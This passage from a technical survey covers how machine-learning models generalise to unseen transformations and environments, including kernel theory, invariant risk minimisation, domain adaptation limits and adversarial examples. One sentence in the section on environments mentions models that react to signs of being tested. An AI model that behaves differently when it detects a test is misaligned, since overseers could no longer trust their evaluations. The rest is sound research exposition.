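Perin and Deny explain the result with a theory of extremely wide networks. As the layers of a network become wider, training it becomes equivalent to kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input. The network's architecture determines this similarity measure, called the kernel, and training does not change it.

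Consider one image of a 4 and one of a 7, each in N poses, with the label +1 for the 4s and −1 for the 7s. Let K be the table of similarities between all 2N images, and leave out one of them. A standard identity gives the error of kernel regression on the missing image i as

(K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ,

up to its sign, where y is the list of labels. Now put the images in alternating order, 4, 7, 4, 7 and so on, and suppose that the pattern of similarities looks the same from every image. Any repeating pattern of numbers around the circle is then a sum of waves, and multiplying a wave by K just rescales it by a number λ, which depends on the wave's frequency. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 form the fastest possible wave, so K⁻¹y equals y divided by that wave's λ. Each diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is the average of 1/λ over all frequencies. Perin and Deny's formula for the error follows:

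error = (1/λ for the fastest wave) / (average of 1/λ over all waves).

The smallest case has two poses of each digit. Let a be the similarity between the two poses of the same digit, and b the similarity between any 4 and any 7. Each image has similarity 1 to itself. The values of λ are 1 + a + 2b, 1 − a (twice) and 1 + a − 2b, and the last belongs to the fastest wave. Suppose the missing image is the upside-down 4, for which the correct prediction is +1.

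| Similarity of the two poses (a) | Similarity of the two digits (b) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 0.2 | +1 |

The prediction has the wrong sign in the first row, where the upside-down 4 is more like a 7 than like an upright 4, and the right sign in the second row, where it is more like the upright 4. The network in the last row is designed to treat the two poses as identical, so it makes no error.

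The training data contain both poses of the 7 with the same label, which is evidence that turning a digit upside down does not change what it is. Kernel regression does not use that evidence. The two 7s affect its prediction only as examples of the other class that are more or less similar to the missing image.

Perin and Deny conclude that two properties of the data determine whether a network gets the missing pose right. It helps if the classes are far apart and the images in each variant set are close together. In their experiments with pairs of digits, the formula closely predicted the error of very wide networks and roughly predicted that of trained networks of ordinary width. To apply it, they had to average the similarities, because real digits do not form the regular pattern it assumes. They also tested the theory on all ten digits, with 13 images of each. As the number of angles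 grew, the accuracy it predicted rose much as a trained network's did.

The formula also gives the expected result for architectures with a built-in invariance. One convolutional network averaged its features over the whole image before classifying it, which made the network invariant to shifts. Its error on a missing shift was zero to numerical precision. On missing rotations, which its design does not cover, the error was low but not zero, and the formula matched it less well.

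Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks prefer simple functions, but Perin and Deny point out that simplicity can mean different things. Although "rotation does not matter" seems a very simple rule, networks tend to find functions that are simple in the sense of being smooth, which means they give similar answers to inputs with similar pixels. An upside-down 4 can have pixels more like those of a 6 than those of an upright 4, so a smooth function may easily mislabel it. A learner that preferred the shortest description of the data might do better.

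The theory applies when the kernel stays fixed during training. Perin and Deny allow that networks whose measure of similarity changes as they learn could learn an invariance, and that other datasets or architectures might give different results. They also cite methods that train on pairs of images, one showing an object and the other a transformed version of it. These methods generalise rotations to new classes of object to some extent. Evidence about stronger models is mixed. In a 2025 comparison by Ollikka and colleagues, which Perin and Deny cite, people recognised objects in unusual poses better than the best image networks and most vision-language models.

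### Averaging many networks

Complete augmentation can produce an invariance that extends well beyond the training data. Perin and Deny cite Gerken and Kessel (2024), who proved this for ensembles of infinitely wide networks, and Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), who proved it for ensembles of networks of finite width. An ensemble averages the outputs of networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

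The reason is closely related to the theorem about YY and YZ. Suppose the training data contain all four quarter-turns of every image, so that turning every image by 90 degrees leaves the dataset as a whole unchanged. Suppose also that neither the starting weights nor the training method favours any orientation. Then the average output for an image must equal the average output for the same image turned by 90 degrees. In the word puzzle, this kind of symmetry forced the method to treat two inputs alike when it should have told them apart, but here the two inputs should be treated alike.

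The result is guaranteed for every possible image, including ones that look nothing like the training data. The guarantee comes from knowledge of the training method rather than tests of the trained networks. Strictly, it applies only to the average over infinitely many networks. With a finite number, a random difference remains that is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so it is about ten times smaller with 100 networks than with one. Perin and Deny, citing Moskalev and colleagues (2023), note that a single network may not be invariant outside its training distribution even after augmentation.

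The result does not apply to Perin and Deny's experiment, where the dataset has no upright 5s. Turning every image changes that dataset, because the 5s are then missing at a different angle. An invariant ensemble can also be wrong, since it may give the same wrong answer to an unfamiliar image at all four angles.

### Assuming an invariance until the data contradict it

Another approach changes what the learner assumes about cases it has not seen. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2021) starts with a learner that has seen the sequence (A, B) with the label C any number of times, but never (B, A). In the usual statistical framework, the data leave the label of (B, A) undefined. A trained network will still produce a label, which depends on its inductive bias.

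Mouli and Ribeiro propose that the learner start with a list of known groups of changes and treat invariance to each as mandatory unless the training data contradict it. For example, a training set with both 6s and 9s contradicts invariance to rotations by 180 degrees, so the learner drops that invariance. If no label in the data depends on whether an image is upside down, the learner keeps the invariance, even if every training image is upright.

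A small example shows how a network can do this. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the listed change swaps them. Any weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can also be written as

u(x₁ + x₂) + v(x₁ − x₂),

where u is half the sum of the two weights and v is half their difference. The first part stays the same after a swap, and the second part changes sign. If training keeps v at zero unless a nonzero value clearly improves the fit, the result is invariant by default but can still depend on the order. Mouli and Ribeiro extend this to larger groups. They average over all the changes in a group to find the weights that are invariant to it, then favour the invariances that barely reduce accuracy on the training data. They report that experiments with sequences and images support the method.

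They justify this by assuming that whoever builds a dataset takes care to vary whatever matters to the task and does not bother to vary the rest. Under this assumption, the fact that all the photographs are upright is evidence that orientation does not affect the label.

Mouli and Ribeiro also show that being invariant to each harmless change may not be enough when relevant changes are present too. Suppose flipping a picture top to bottom is harmless, but a quarter-turn matters. Flipping the picture and then turning it gives the same result as turning it and then flipping it left to right. A model that ignores only top-to-bottom flips may therefore react to a harmless flip made before the turn. They prove that this problem does not arise if the harmless changes form a normal subgroup. Roughly, this means that a harmless change made before a relevant one can always be replaced by some harmless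 change made after it. Reordering the colour channels and rotating an image meet this condition because they give the same result in either order.

The proposal gives a clear answer where the data alone give none, but it can fail when a relevant change is rare. Almost everyone's heart is on the left, so a collection of chest X-rays may contain no heart on the right. If invariance to mirroring is on the list, nothing in the data contradicts it, and the learner keeps it. A model trained to flag abnormal X-rays would then treat a right-sided heart as normal. A few X-rays of right-sided hearts from another hospital would contradict the assumption.

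## How many environments are enough

An environment is one setting with its own distribution of inputs and correct answers, such as a hospital, a type of camera or a group of users. Testing and deployment can also be two environments, which matters for models that react to signs of being tested. Data from a second hospital could correct the model that had never seen a right-sided heart, because the patients would be different. The scanners and staff would also be different, and nobody has a list of the changes that turn one hospital's X-rays into another's. Where such a list exists, the results on learning an invariance from examples apply.

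Suppose a developer tests a model in ten hospitals and it meets its accuracy target in all of them. If the ten are a random sample of the hospitals that might use the model, the formula for clean test records applies with n = 10, however many patients each hospital has. At 95% confidence, the model may still miss its target in up to 26% of hospitals. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 hospitals. Developers seldom have that many or choose them at random, so researchers have asked what further assumptions would make a few environments enough.

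### Inputs that the training environments lack

Suppose the training hospitals treat only adults, and a fifth of the patients at a new hospital are children. This is a support mismatch, because the new environment gives positive probability to inputs outside the training support. If the model is wrong about 5% of adults in both places, its error rate at the new hospital could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, depending on its error rate on children. More data on adults would not narrow that range.

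Chen and Xia (2026) prove a general version of this point in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The training distribution determines the probability of each label only for inputs that can occur in training. Any label probabilities for other inputs are consistent with it. Some older error bounds use an average of these probabilities over the new environment to measure how much the labelling rule differs between environments. This average has no definite value when the new environment includes inputs that cannot occur in training (a support mismatch).

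### Assumptions about a new environment

In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled examples from a training environment and unlabelled inputs from a new one. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make this possible:

- **Unchanged labelling rule:** any given input has the same correct answer in both environments. Researchers call this covariate shift.
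- **Similar inputs:** the two distributions of unlabelled inputs are close.
- **One good classifier:** some classifier available to the learner has a low error rate in both environments.

They proved that an unchanged labelling rule plus only one of the other two assumptions is not enough. In either case, for any learning method and any amount of data, some labelling gives the method at least an even chance of mislabelling half or more of the new inputs.

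A learner can fail in a new environment even if the rule stays the same and one classifier is right in both the old and new environments. Suppose that inputs are numbers and that each classifier answers "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. Every training input is 10, with the answer "yes", and every new input is 50. If the correct answer at 50 is "yes", a threshold of 100 is right in both environments. If it is "no", a threshold of 30 is right in both. The learner sees the same training data in either case, so whichever answer it gives at 50, it is wrong about every new input in one of the two cases.

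*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a construction with interleaved points in which the rule is unchanged and the inputs are similar. Suppose the training inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 99, all with the answer "no", and the new inputs are the even numbers from 2 to 100, all with the answer "yes". The rule "even means yes" holds in both environments. Any interval contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones, so the two sets of inputs are nearly identical for a threshold classifier. Each environment has a threshold that makes no errors there. But for every threshold, the error rates in the two environments add up to at least 100%, so a threshold with a low error rate in training has a high error rate on the new inputs.

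Similar inputs and one good classifier are enough together, even without an unchanged rule. Let h be the learner's classifier and g the one with the lowest total error over both environments, and call that total λ. Let D be the largest difference between the two environments in how often any two available classifiers disagree. Then:

1. In the new environment, h is wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree.
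2. The disagreement rate of h and g in the new environment is at most D above their rate in training.
3. In training, h and g disagree only where one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives

error of h in the new environment ≤ error of h in training + D + λ.

With a training error of 2%, D = 3% and λ = 1%, the error in the new environment is at most 6%. A developer can estimate D from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ requires labels from the new environment, which the learner is assumed not to have.

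One popular method gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben David and colleagues prove that it can help greatly in one task and do great damage in another that looks the same to the learner. For example, suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the correct answer is "yes" except between 85 and 95, and the learner must choose a threshold below which it answers "yes" and above which it answers "no". The best threshold is 85, which is wrong only about inputs above 95. If every new input lies above 95, reweighting moves the threshold to 100 and removes all the errors. But if the correct answer above 95 has changed to "no", the original threshold is right about every new input and the reweighted one is always wrong.

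### Sample sizes that grow with the number of inputs

The training environment can contain every input of the new one and still leave the learner with too little data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, make very generous assumptions. The labelling rule stays the same, every input is at least half as common in training as in the new environment, and the correct answer in the new environment is either always "yes" or always "no". A single labelled example from the new environment would settle which. Without one, the learner needs at least

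√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N)

examples from the two environments together, where N is the number of possible inputs, ε is the permitted error rate and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it.

The square root comes from how many examples it takes for two inputs to match by chance. Suppose half of all possible inputs have the answer "yes", with no pattern to them. Training draws from all the inputs, and the new environment draws from only the "yes" half or only the "no" half. A new input is no help unless it exactly matches a labelled training input. With ε and δ both at 10%, inputs with 20 yes/no features require nearly 800 examples, and inputs with 54 features require about 104 million. Most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new environment, which are often easy to collect.

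Real labels usually follow patterns, so this is a harsh case. But Redko and colleagues report a similar bound for rules that change only gradually from one input to the next, where the required number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Representations that hide the environment

Another approach is to give the classifier a representation, a list of features computed from the input, chosen so that the environments look alike. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, work out when this succeeds, assuming that the learner has unlimited data from one environment, that the best prediction for any input is the same everywhere, and that every environment calls for the same set of predictions. Under these assumptions, a classifier trained in any one environment is guaranteed to do as well as possible in all the others if and only if the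 representation keeps the information needed to predict the label in every environment and has the same support (set of possible values) in each.

One example is a classifier trained on photographs of animals and then applied to sketches. If the representation keeps the drawing style, the sketches fall in a region where the classifier had no training data. If it discards too much, dogs and cats become indistinguishable. The right representation maps a sketched dog to the same place as some photographed dog.

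Choosing such a representation requires some knowledge of the new environment. Ruan and colleagues compare learned representations with a constant one, which is the same for every input. They prove that for every environment outside the training support where a learned representation beats the constant one, there are many where it does worse. This result resembles the no-free-lunch theorems and is open to the same objection about equal weighting.

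They suggest captions as a practical source of the missing knowledge. A photograph and a sketch of a dog often have similar captions, so training a model to match images with captions encourages it to ignore the style and keep the animal. They suggest this explains CLIP's robustness. That explanation fits less well with evidence that CLIP relied heavily on training images from the test domain, though both explanations could be partly right.

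### Invariant risk minimisation

When a developer has labelled data from several environments, the differences between them may show which features to ignore. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that tells cows from camels by the background, because most cows stand on grass and most camels in deserts. Photographs from Ireland show mostly cows on grass, while many from India show cows in city streets. The best way to use the background to identify the animal therefore differs between the two countries, unlike the best way to use the animal's shape.

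Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2019. Invariant risk minimisation splits a model into a part Φ that extracts features and a classifier β that uses them. It then solves this problem:

minimise the average error of β on Φ over the training environments, such that β is the best classifier for Φ in every one of them.

The hope is that only features with a stable relation to the label can satisfy the condition, so the resulting model should work in every environment, including unsampled ones.

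Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested this hope in a simple mathematical model. Each input has invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and varying features, which do not. For a label y of +1 or −1, the features follow bell curves centred on y times a mean. This mean is the same in every environment for the invariant features, but differs between environments for the varying ones. The learner receives only a mixture of the features, but has unlimited data from each environment.

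When the mixture and the learner's features are both linear, the method finds the best predictor that uses only the invariant features, provided the environments are not degenerate and outnumber the dimensions of the varying features. If there are instead no more environments than dimensions, and the environments' means are linearly independent, the best solution to the problem relies on varying features. For example, with 1,000 varying features and ten hospitals, up to 991 independent combinations of those features can still satisfy the condition. More patients per hospital would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

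### A direction that looks invariant

The smallest interesting case has two environments and two varying features, v₁ and v₂. Both features have variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. For the class y = +1, the mean of (v₁, v₂) is (2, 0) in the first environment and (0, 2) in the second. For y = −1, the means have the opposite signs.

Neither feature is reliable alone, since each is informative in one environment and useless in the other. But the combination (v₁ + v₂)/√2, which measures how far an input lies in the direction (1, 1), has mean √2 and variance 1 for y = +1 in both environments. Its relation to the label is the same in each, so no amount of data from these two environments could reveal that the relation changes in others. A classifier that uses only the sign of this combination is right 92% of the time.

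Suppose a third environment has mean (−2, −2). The combination then has mean −2√2 for y = +1, so it usually has the wrong sign, and accuracy falls to about 0.2%.

Let the model also have one truly invariant feature, with mean y and variance 1. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best classifier for each choice of features.

| Features used | Environments 1 and 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|
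| Invariant feature | 84 | 84 |
| Combination of varying features | 92 | 0.2 |
| Both | 96 | 4 |

All three choices satisfy the condition in the two training environments, and invariant risk minimisation selects the last because it has the lowest error there. Ordinary training on the pooled data produces the same classifier, so the invariance condition makes no difference in this example.

Training on the third environment as well would solve the problem. A combination p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ has the same mean in all three only if 2p₁ = 2p₂ = −2p₁ − 2p₂, which forces both weights to be zero. A third environment with mean (1, 1) would not help, because that point lies halfway between the first two means and the misleading combination therefore has the same mean there too. The theorem excludes degenerate cases of this kind.

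### Non-linear features and the practical method

With non-linear features, having more environments than dimensions may still not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor using balls in the space of the varying features, one around the centre of each training environment and one around that centre's mirror image for the other class. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it also uses the varying features, as an ordinary model would.

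In many dimensions, nearly all of an environment's data lie at about the same distance from their centre. With 1,000 varying features and balls whose radius is 22% larger than that distance, less than one training example in ten trillion falls outside the balls. The predictor is therefore indistinguishable from an invariant one on any training set of realistic size, and it almost perfectly satisfies the practical version of the method. In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, almost every input falls outside the balls. If the varying features there point strongly towards the wrong label, the error rate can exceed 97%.

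This predictor is one of the functions that pass every test and fail elsewhere. The theorem proves that it exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the model can in effect memorise where each one lies.

The original problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version replaces its condition with a penalty. The penalty checks only whether multiplying the model's output by a constant would reduce the error in any environment. Kamath and colleagues show that a model can pass this check without being invariant.

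In the example, a model predicts a label from the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. Shape points to the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour points to the wrong label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the average loss, based on squared error, for the best predictor under each method.

| Method | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
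|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical version, strictly enforced | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version relies on colour more than ordinary training does. Its choice would not change however many environments were added in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits in this setting, however, the practical version did only about as badly as ordinary training. It did much better than ordinary training on the problem that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed to illustrate it, where colour was a stronger signal than shape.

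### When fewer environments are enough

The requirement that environments outnumber varying dimensions applies to one method in one model. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2022) gives a method that provably needs far fewer environments under stronger assumptions.

Kamath and colleagues show that whether the training environments are enough depends heavily on how environments vary. Suppose a number θ between 0 and 1 describes each environment, and the distribution of the data changes continuously with θ. Training on all of the infinitely many environments with θ below 1/4 may still not reveal which invariances hold for the rest, because the distribution can begin to change in a new way at a higher θ.

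Suppose the distribution is an analytic function of θ, which roughly means that its behaviour over any short range determines its behaviour everywhere, as with a polynomial. If there are also finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments are enough for the original condition to identify the invariances.

The worked example above failed with two environments because it had infinitely many possible combinations of features, so one was bound to match in both. A finite set of inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways. Each misleading grouping would match in two environments only by coincidence, and because there are finitely many groupings, these coincidences are negligible even taken together.

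A learner that has identified every invariance may still choose badly among them. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, either of two features gives an invariant predictor, but only one of the predictors has the same loss in every environment. If the other has a lower loss in all the training environments, the learner will choose it, even though its loss is higher in some other environments.

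These results concern features that the model should ignore, but the training environments also need to cover the features that it should use. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, assume that the training environments together contain every possible value of the causal features, those that determine the label. For the cows and camels, this means that each kind of animal shape has to appear somewhere in training, though not against every background. Without such an assumption, a model that ignored the background perfectly could still misclassify an unfamiliar breed of cow.

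Chen and Xia replace this coverage requirement with an assumption of smoothness. They find the cheapest way to turn the training distribution into the new one by moving probability from each input to others, mostly nearby. This pairs training inputs with new inputs. Let A be the cost of the move, which is at least the average distance between paired inputs, and let B be the average difference between the label distributions within a pair. If the loss changes by at most a per unit of distance between inputs and at most b per unit of difference between labels, then

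new error ≤ training error + aA + bB.

Each input in a pair can occur in its own environment, so B has a definite value even if the two supports do not overlap. A developer can estimate A and B from samples, but estimating B requires labels from the new environment. The bound can also be very loose, since a is large for a network whose output changes abruptly. The bound is better suited to measuring the gap to an environment the developer has already sampled than to giving a guarantee for an unseen one.

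### Comparison with ordinary training

Invariance-seeking methods have not consistently outperformed ordinary training on benchmarks that train a model in some environments and test it in another. Vuong and colleagues cite several comparisons from 2021 and 2022 that reached this conclusion under fair rules for choosing each method's settings. By contrast, Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for invariant risk minimisation partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which a developer could not do for an environment that is truly new.

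Vuong and colleagues report much better results for ensembles, including methods that average a network's weights from different points in its training. They argue that methods which force environments to look alike can discard information about the causal features, while ensembles tend to preserve it. With few environments, a developer can't check whether a feature is invariant, so keeping more of the useful features is a reasonable precaution. Vuong and colleagues' own method, which aligns environments while trying to keep this information, did better than the alternatives in their experiments. Ruan and colleagues reported the best results at the time on DomainBed, a widely used collection of such benchmarks, by further training CLIP's representations. Because CLIP's training was already broad, this result is weak evidence that an invariance method can succeed with only a few environments.

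## Small perturbations and whether adversarial examples are inevitable

Small changes to an image are easy to define, whereas nobody can list all the differences between two hospitals. A common definition includes every change that alters each colour value by at most a fixed amount. Networks fail badly even on this narrow set of changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The network's accuracy is 0% if a photograph counts as correct only when a search finds no small change that makes the network err.

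The two figures are compatible because an error rate measures how many inputs the model gets wrong, whereas robustness depends on how far away the nearest of those inputs is. Suppose one floor tile in every hundred is cracked, and the cracked tiles form a regular grid, ten tiles apart. No tile is then more than five steps from a cracked one, with diagonal steps allowed. The cracked tiles have to be carefully arranged for this to happen on a floor, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, any arrangement of errors can have the same effect if the inputs are evenly spread.

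### Concentration of measure on a sphere

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Suppose for now that these lists are evenly spread over a sphere of radius 1, so the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1. Each square is then 1/3,072 on average, so a typical number is about 0.018 in size.

We can call any direction north. A point's height above the equator is only one of its many coordinates, so almost every point lies very close to the equator. Widening the southern half of the sphere by a small distance therefore captures nearly all of the northern half too. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. A theorem from 1951 shows that any other region covering half the sphere, however irregular its shape, grows at least as much when widened by the same distance.

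Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use this theorem to prove a limit for every classifier on the sphere. They measure distance along the surface, so two random points are about 1.57 apart. Let n be the number of dimensions. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a class that the classifier assigns to at most half the sphere. The rest of the sphere then covers at least half.
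2. Widen the rest by a distance ε. The part still uncovered is at most √(π/8) exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
3. An example of the class is safe only if it lies in the uncovered part. If the class is nowhere more than V times as dense as an even spread, the chance of this is at most V times the size of that part.

So the classifier gets a random example of the class wrong, or assigns a different class to some point within ε of it, with probability at least

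1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

The table gives this probability for V = 2, the value for a class spread evenly over half the sphere. An input of 784 numbers is the size of a small greyscale image of a digit.

| Distance ε | 784 numbers | 3,072 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | no information | 32% |
| 0.03 | 12% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 97.3% |
| 0.1 | 97.5% | 99.99997% |

When each input consists of 3,072 numbers, fewer than one in three million inputs is safe from adversarial changes of size 0.1, which is about 6% of the distance between two random points.

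The same geometry explains how a classifier can have a low error rate and still have errors near most inputs. If it is wrong on 1% of the sphere, at least 99% of the sphere lies within a distance of 0.084 of an error. If it is wrong on only one millionth of the sphere, a distance of 0.13 is enough. A statistical guarantee of one failure in a million therefore does not rule out a failure close to almost every input.

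Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had earlier proved a bound for points on spheres that links a classifier's error rate to the average distance from a point to the nearest error. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended this result to all distributions that concentrate in a similar way. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) studied images that a generative model produces from Gaussian noise.

These results use two definitions of failure. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point that the classifier puts in a different class, even if the correct class is different there too. If the correct class is the hemisphere a point lies in, even a perfect classifier would fail by this definition, because almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody count only nearby points that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect classifier makes no errors,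 so their theorem applies only to classifiers that already make some.

### Colour values between 0 and 1

Real images do not lie on a sphere. Their colour values usually run from 0 to 1, so they lie in a cube. For changes measured by straight-line distance, Shafahi and colleagues prove that the probability is at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. With U = 2, at least 99.9% of examples are misclassified or have a differently classified point within a distance of 1. Two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart. Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for an adversary who may change a few values by any amount. With 100 changes among the 3,072 values, the corresponding figure is at least 84%.

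The theorem is much weaker for the limit that benchmarks use most often, which lets each colour value change by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. For this limit, the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative. A better proof could not strengthen the result much, as a simple example shows. If a classifier only checks whether one particular colour value is above 1/2, and the points are evenly spread over the cube, a permitted change could alter its answer for only about 6% of them.

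### Real images are not evenly spread

The theorems give weak bounds for data that occupy a tiny part of the space. Suppose every cat image lies within 60 degrees of one point on the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, that region covers less than 10^−190 of the sphere, so V is above 10^190. The bound then gives no information until ε reaches about 0.54 radians, or 31 degrees. This is expected because a classifier that labels the whole hemisphere around that point "cat" keeps every cat image at least 30 degrees from the boundary.

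Shafahi and colleagues argue that the spread of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They replaced each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of four identical pixels, which quadruples the number of dimensions without making the task harder. They prove that the limit on robustness stays the same, except that all distances double. Networks trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10, which also have ten classes and contain 3,072 numbers each, were far easier to fool than networks trained on the enlarged digits, which contain 3,136. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are strongly correlated, so digits occupy a smaller part of the space than photographs do.

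Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, measured how closely real image datasets behave like the sphere. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when widened. If a classifier made all its errors in that region, it would be as robust as its error rate allows. The table compares the best regions they found with networks from 2018 that were adversarially trained, meaning trained on images altered to cause errors. All figures are percentages of images. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for photographs.

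| Images | Error on unchanged images | Error under permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained network | 1.2 | 10.7 |
| Digits, best region | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Photographs, trained network | 12.7 | 53.0 |
| Photographs, best region | 14.2 | 29.2 |

Concentration could therefore account for most of the network's failures on digits, but only about half of those on photographs. Its contribution may be smaller still, since a better search might find regions that grow even less. However, the regions show only that a classifier whose errors all fall inside them could exist, and a learning method may be unable to find one.

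Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that concentrated data are necessary for robustness when the input dimension n is high. If some classifier is robust to changes of size ε, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε). The constant depends on the classifier, and the theorem implies little in some easy cases. For example, if 95% of the images are dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is very robust, however spread out the images are.

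Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that one does exist if each class has its own region and almost none of its examples lie within 2ε of another class's region. The classifier assigns to each class all points within ε of its region and settles any overlaps with little loss of accuracy.

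In one example from Pal and colleagues, two classes lie on a sphere. The first class lies within 0.1 of a point P, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class has no upper limit near P, so the bound from Shafahi and colleagues gives no information. If a classifier places its boundary at a distance of 0.5 from P, no change of up to 0.4 can move a member of the first class across it. In 3,072 dimensions, the same is true of all but a negligible share of the second class. The earlier theorems still hold, but they are informative only for classes without such dense regions. Pal and colleagues also cite human vision as evidence that natural images allow robust classification.

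### Limits that take the labels into account

The measurements of concentration use only the images, not their labels, so relabeling every photograph at random would leave the measurements unchanged even though it would make the task impossible. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, add that the region that grows least may lie far from any boundary between classes, where a sensible classifier makes no mistakes.

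They expected real classifiers to err more often on ambiguous images, and tested this with labels that several people had given to each CIFAR-10 test image. Their uncertainty score for an image is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. If 60% of people say "cat", 40% say "dog" and the official label is "cat", the score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. The score averaged below 0.1 over all test images, and between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that the most robust networks got wrong.

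Zhang and Evans then searched only for regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a classifier with at least 8% error on unchanged images, this lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under changes of 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, still 16 points lower. A classifier with fewer errors, or with errors on less ambiguous images, could exceed the 82% limit.

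### Existence, data and computation

Even if a robust classifier exists, the learner may have too little data or computing time to find it. Schmidt and colleagues made the point about data in their 2018 paper *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies inputs made of yes/no features and an adversary who may flip some of them. A function fails at an input if it gives a wrong answer there or at any input the adversary can reach from it. In the paper's simplest example, the first two features always agree in the data, and the correct answer equals either the first feature or the second. Both rules fit every example, so a learner makes no errors on unaltered inputs whichever it picks. But the rules disagree if the adversary flips one of the two features. However much data from this distribution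 the learner sees, the function it returns therefore fails on at least half the inputs under one of the two rules.

A distribution can also contain every input but produce the informative ones too rarely. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, if the learner must cope with every possible distribution, only trivial classes of functions are robustly learnable from a number of examples that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. This holds even when the adversary can flip just one feature. Montasser and colleagues' more favourable results for listed changes assumed a weaker adversary or allowed more examples.

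The problem can arise even when every input is equally likely. Suppose there are 100 features and the answer is "yes" only if 40 particular ones are all present. This happens about once in a trillion random inputs, so a million training examples will almost certainly all have the answer "no", and a learner cannot work out from them which 40 features matter. About half of the 40 are present in a typical input, so an adversary who can flip 25 features can turn about 96% of inputs into a "yes". Gourdeau and colleagues prove that rules of this kind are robustly learnable when the number of flips grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of features. If it grows faster, no reasonable number of random examples is enough.

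The difficulty disappears if the learner can ask for the correct answer to inputs it chooses. The answer is always "yes" when all 100 features are present. From there, the learner can remove each feature in turn, leaving the other 99 in place. The answer changes only when the missing feature is one of the 40, so the learner can find the whole rule with 100 questions. This works for the same reason as the 21 tests that settled the affine case in the shoe example: the learner knows what form the rule takes.

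Computation can also limit robust learning. Gourdeau and colleagues cite work showing that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, there is enough data to learn some problems robustly but no efficient way to do it. Their own proof makes a weaker assumption, that some ordinary learning problems are hard. It also applies to learners that can ask questions, as long as the original problem is still hard for them. These proofs use problems constructed to be hard, so they don't show that learning to recognise photographs robustly is hard.

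### The exponential-misalignment hypothesis

Salvatore and colleagues offer an explanation based on the trained networks themselves. For each class, they consider all possible images to which a network gives at least 90% confidence, and call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. They then estimate how many dimensions the set has. One of their two measures is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of a sample of images along its main directions, the ratio is

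(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the sample varies equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20.

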